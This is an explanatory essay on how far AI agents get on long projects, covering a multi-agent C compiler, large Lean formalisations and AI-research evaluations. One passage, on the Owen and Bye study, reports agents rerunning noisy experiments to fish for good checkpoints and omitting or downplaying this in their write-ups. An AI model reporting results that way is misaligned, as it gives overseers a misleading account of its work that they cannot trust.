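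Easy checks also help developers train models, because software can reward correct results. But Greenblatt thinks they help more while the agent is working. He thinks agents perform much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only their trainers can check. The difference in performance between tasks only trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems smaller to him.

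Greenblatt takes the results as a sign that superexponential growth has already begun. If error recovery eventually allows projects of any length, as he argues, doublings should get easier beyond some point. Agents should reach that point sooner on tasks that are easy to check, because they can notice mistakes more easily. His evidence is that horizons on these tasks exceed those on METR's suite by more than he expected. He had expected a factor of about four, but he estimated 20 and thought that well over 100 was plausible. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the rate he gives for 2025.

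However, this factor compares two kinds of task at one date, so it can't show whether doubling times are getting shorter. That would require measurements of several successive models' horizons on easily checked tasks, which Greenblatt doesn't have.

His own forecast suggests another explanation for very fast growth, which is that success on these tasks may fall only slowly as they get longer. For the end of 2026, he expected a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. If the first is a working year of 2,000 hours and the second is a working day of eight hours, METR's formula implies that doubling the length of a task would lower an agent's chance of success from 50% to only about 43%. On METR's suite, where the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the same doubling would lower it to about 35%.

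When success falls this gently with task length, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which agents succeed half the time. If a better model doubles the odds of success on every task, this 50% horizon grows 5.7-fold on the gentle curve and 2.2-fold on the steeper one. Horizons on easily checked tasks could therefore double about twice as fast as on METR's suite, even if no doubling is easier than the one before. The argument for unlimited task length also depends on agents being able to repair almost every kind of error, because even a small constant share of irreparable errors limits the length they can reach.

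### A C compiler built in 2,000 sessions

One of the demonstrations that influenced Greenblatt was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the programming language C. They worked for two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

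The agents did this in nearly 2,000 sessions. On average, a session cost about $10, produced 70,000 tokens and added 50 lines to the finished program. Each began with an empty context window. The agent read the project's notes, claimed a task by creating a small file so that other agents wouldn't take it, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and ended the session. No agent was in charge, and most took the next most obvious problem. Carlini had specified parts of the design in advance. Although the project was long, no single agent had to do much long-range planning.

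Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He kept their output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the context window. He also added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks on every change.

He also had to intervene when the agents began to compile Linux. Until then, each agent had worked on a different test from a set of hundreds, but compiling Linux was a single test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

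Carlini solved this by compiling a random majority of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the bug was not in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, an agent could compile more of that share with GCC until it found the file that caused the failure. When each test halves the number of possible files, ten tests can find one bad file among 1,000. The method let the agents work on different bugs again. A person devised this way of dividing the task, and it required a compiler that already worked.

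The compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but the programs it compiles run more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on PC processors. The software blogger Simon Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write.

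Carlini tried hard to remove several of the remaining faults and often failed, because fixes and new features frequently broke something else. A simple model shows why this can stop a project altogether. If every repair introduces b new faults on average, removing 1,000 faults takes

1,000 / (1 − b)

repairs. That is 1,250 when b is 0.2, 2,000 when it is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.9. When b reaches 1, the agents never finish. If b rises as the program grows, because more code depends on every part, there is a size beyond which more rounds of testing and fixing don't help.

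Better models can raise this limit. Carlini had tried the same project with every earlier model in the Claude 4 series. Most could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large program. Opus 4.6 got much further before it also got stuck. Newer models can therefore get further on long projects, but they still seem to reach a limit rather than being able to continue indefinitely.

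### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete proof of this kind for the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with direction from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, which took an average of about 440 lines and 200,000 output tokens each.

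The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement further or ask which statements were ready to work on. Early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of what depended on what and duplicated one another's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform.

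The checking of the proof was nearly perfect. Anthropic used separate software to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's standard library, so the agents couldn't have proved something easier by mistake. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalise the theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that he compiled the proof and checked it himself.

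Exact checks remove one of the main difficulties of long projects. Once Lean accepts a theorem, an agent can use it thousands of theorems later without rereading its proof. In the payroll rebuild, by contrast, a module can pass its tests on day two, and the agent may discover only in week three that it stores hours in the wrong format. Agents writing a Lean proof can't unknowingly build on an invalid proof, though they can still choose unhelpful definitions or split a theorem badly.

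They also had a published argument to follow. Buzzard thinks the work faithfully follows the early literature and adds no new mathematics. His own project had £1 million over five years, but that doesn't show how long people would take to do the same job. He had promised to prove less of the theorem, but also to contribute to Lean's library and write a guide to help people explore the modern proof.

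In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run that used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of a newer model, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. They used a third as many tokens as the first team, or about two million per agent, and their proof was a seventh as long.

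Since early attempts without Prove2Me had failed, this suggests that newer models are better at coordinating a large project. But the second team began with 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions they used and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. This head start left it with less planning to do and may explain some of the savings.

In October, Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, formalised a much longer argument, a proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

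The agents could not simply translate the published proof, because it had gaps. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from it, the largest of which required proving one theorem in a different way. The work also produced a new result in group theory. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, includes the initial plan they gave the agents and lists 31 human contributors. Because so many people were involved, the project is good evidence of what a company can do with agents, but weaker evidence of what agents can do alone.

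### Research with weaker feedback

Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task, which was to improve something others had already optimised. They could check their results easily, but they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Being able to check results easily evidently isn't enough when a task needs new ideas.

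*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a way to improve a model after its initial training. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of a recent human method that the agents had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Once the researchers allowed for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have relied on older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

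These agents did have a score to work towards, but each measurement required an expensive training run, and chance affected the result. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments and reported the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own.

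Random variation can make such reruns look like progress. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. In software, trying again until the test passes usually produces a better program, but when the score is noisy it can produce a false result, so a person has to check everything the agent reports.

Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having research ideas and carrying them out are still obstacles.

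Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a clearer split between agents' engineering and research abilities. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. This fits METR's finding that models could do week-long software tasks but designed no useful tests of AI systems.

Research judgment is improving quickly, however. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so at that rate they would have matched the experts less than four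 months earlier.

In March, Greenblatt thought that judgment was improving substantially more slowly than general agentic skills, and that it carried over poorly from one field to another. *TasteVal* is evidence against the first view, at least for choosing AI experiments. It is less relevant to the second, because all eight tasks were in AI research. A higher efficiency also doesn't show that the model could direct a research project for months, since that requires deciding which questions are worth asking as well.

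### Comparing the cases

The length in human time is uncertain in most of these cases, so the table gives the size of the source material or the kind of task where nobody has estimated it:

| Case | Length | Checking | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, two software projects | 3 to 30 person-years | Cheap tests | One to two hours of guidance, then reminders | 3 to 12 months of useful work |
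| Carlini, C compiler | Many weeks or months, according to Cotra | Large test suites and GCC | Main design choices, tests and a way to divide the Linux task | Compiles Linux, but slow output and hard to extend |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | Thousands of pages of sources | Exact at every step | One researcher and a special platform | Complete proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | The same theorem | Exact at every step | Milestones and 47 proved lemmas, but no steering | Complete proof |
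| Axiom, classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | Exact at every step | Initial plan and continuing direction by staff | Complete proof |
| Redwood Research, AI research task | Open-ended | Cheap | Guidance and a harness | Between a few days' and just over a week's progress |
| Owen and Bye, new training method | One research paper | Expensive and noisy | A starting method to improve on | 15% of the human gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for Fable 5 |
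| Kirgis and colleagues | Two research questions | Judgment of the original authors | Agents did all the engineering | Authors rejected both results |
| *TasteVal* | Eight open-ended research tasks | Results of experiments | A fixed coding agent ran the experiments | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |

### Selection of successes

People are more likely to publish successes than failures, but estimating a time horizon requires counting both. If agents had a 5% chance of finishing a year-long project and 20 teams each tried one, there would be a 64% chance of at least one success. Readers might hear only about the successes, even though the agents' 50% time horizon would be far below a year.

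This probably isn't the whole explanation. Carlini used the compiler project as a test before any model could do it well, and Greenblatt reported disappointing results alongside good ones. He also found that repeated runs with different instructions gave surprisingly similar results. Formal proofs have a longer record of success. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which Axiom published a week after its work on finite simple groups, presented a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Three projects of this size in about two months are unlikely to be flukes.

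The choice of projects creates a selection effect that is harder to dismiss. People chose most of the successful projects because software could check them, and most reproduced something that already existed. Agents could imitate GCC when building the compiler and work from published arguments when writing the proofs. Greenblatt found agents especially good at making replacements for existing software, which supplies both a detailed specification and the right answers. These cases show how far agents can get with such help, but not how often they would succeed on a random sample of month-long jobs.

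### Checking, length and divided work

The tasks in the table that agents failed at are not longer than the ones they completed. Agents finished a proof based on 15,000 pages of mathematics but couldn't match the gain from one research paper. Length therefore probably doesn't explain where they fail, although the cases also differ in their models, budgets and need for new ideas.

The compiler allows a cleaner comparison, because the model and the project stayed the same when Carlini changed how the agents tested Linux. The change let them make progress again. They could already tell that Linux didn't work, but they needed a test that showed each of them a separate fault. Good feedback therefore has to be precise as well as easy to get. But the compiler also got harder to improve as it grew, despite extensive tests, so its size still mattered.

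Precise checks also make a project easier to divide, and Cotra says that long projects tend to divide well, so it is unclear whether these projects are really long tasks. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need, instead of the time one person would.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose each of the 29,500 theorems in the first Fermat proof would take a person one day. One person would need about 118 working years to prove them all, but a large enough team could finish in about 200 days if no theorem depended on a chain of more than 200 others. Doubling the number of theorems without lengthening the chains would double the time one person needs, but a large enough team would still finish in about 200 days.

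Agents that can already coordinate such a project might double its size with more computing power and little new skill. Greenblatt expects something close to this, but it applies only while the work can still be divided into pieces that agents can check separately. The compiler and the formal proofs were unlike the work that Cotra suggests may be a true year-long task, in which a mathematician struggles with one hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough.
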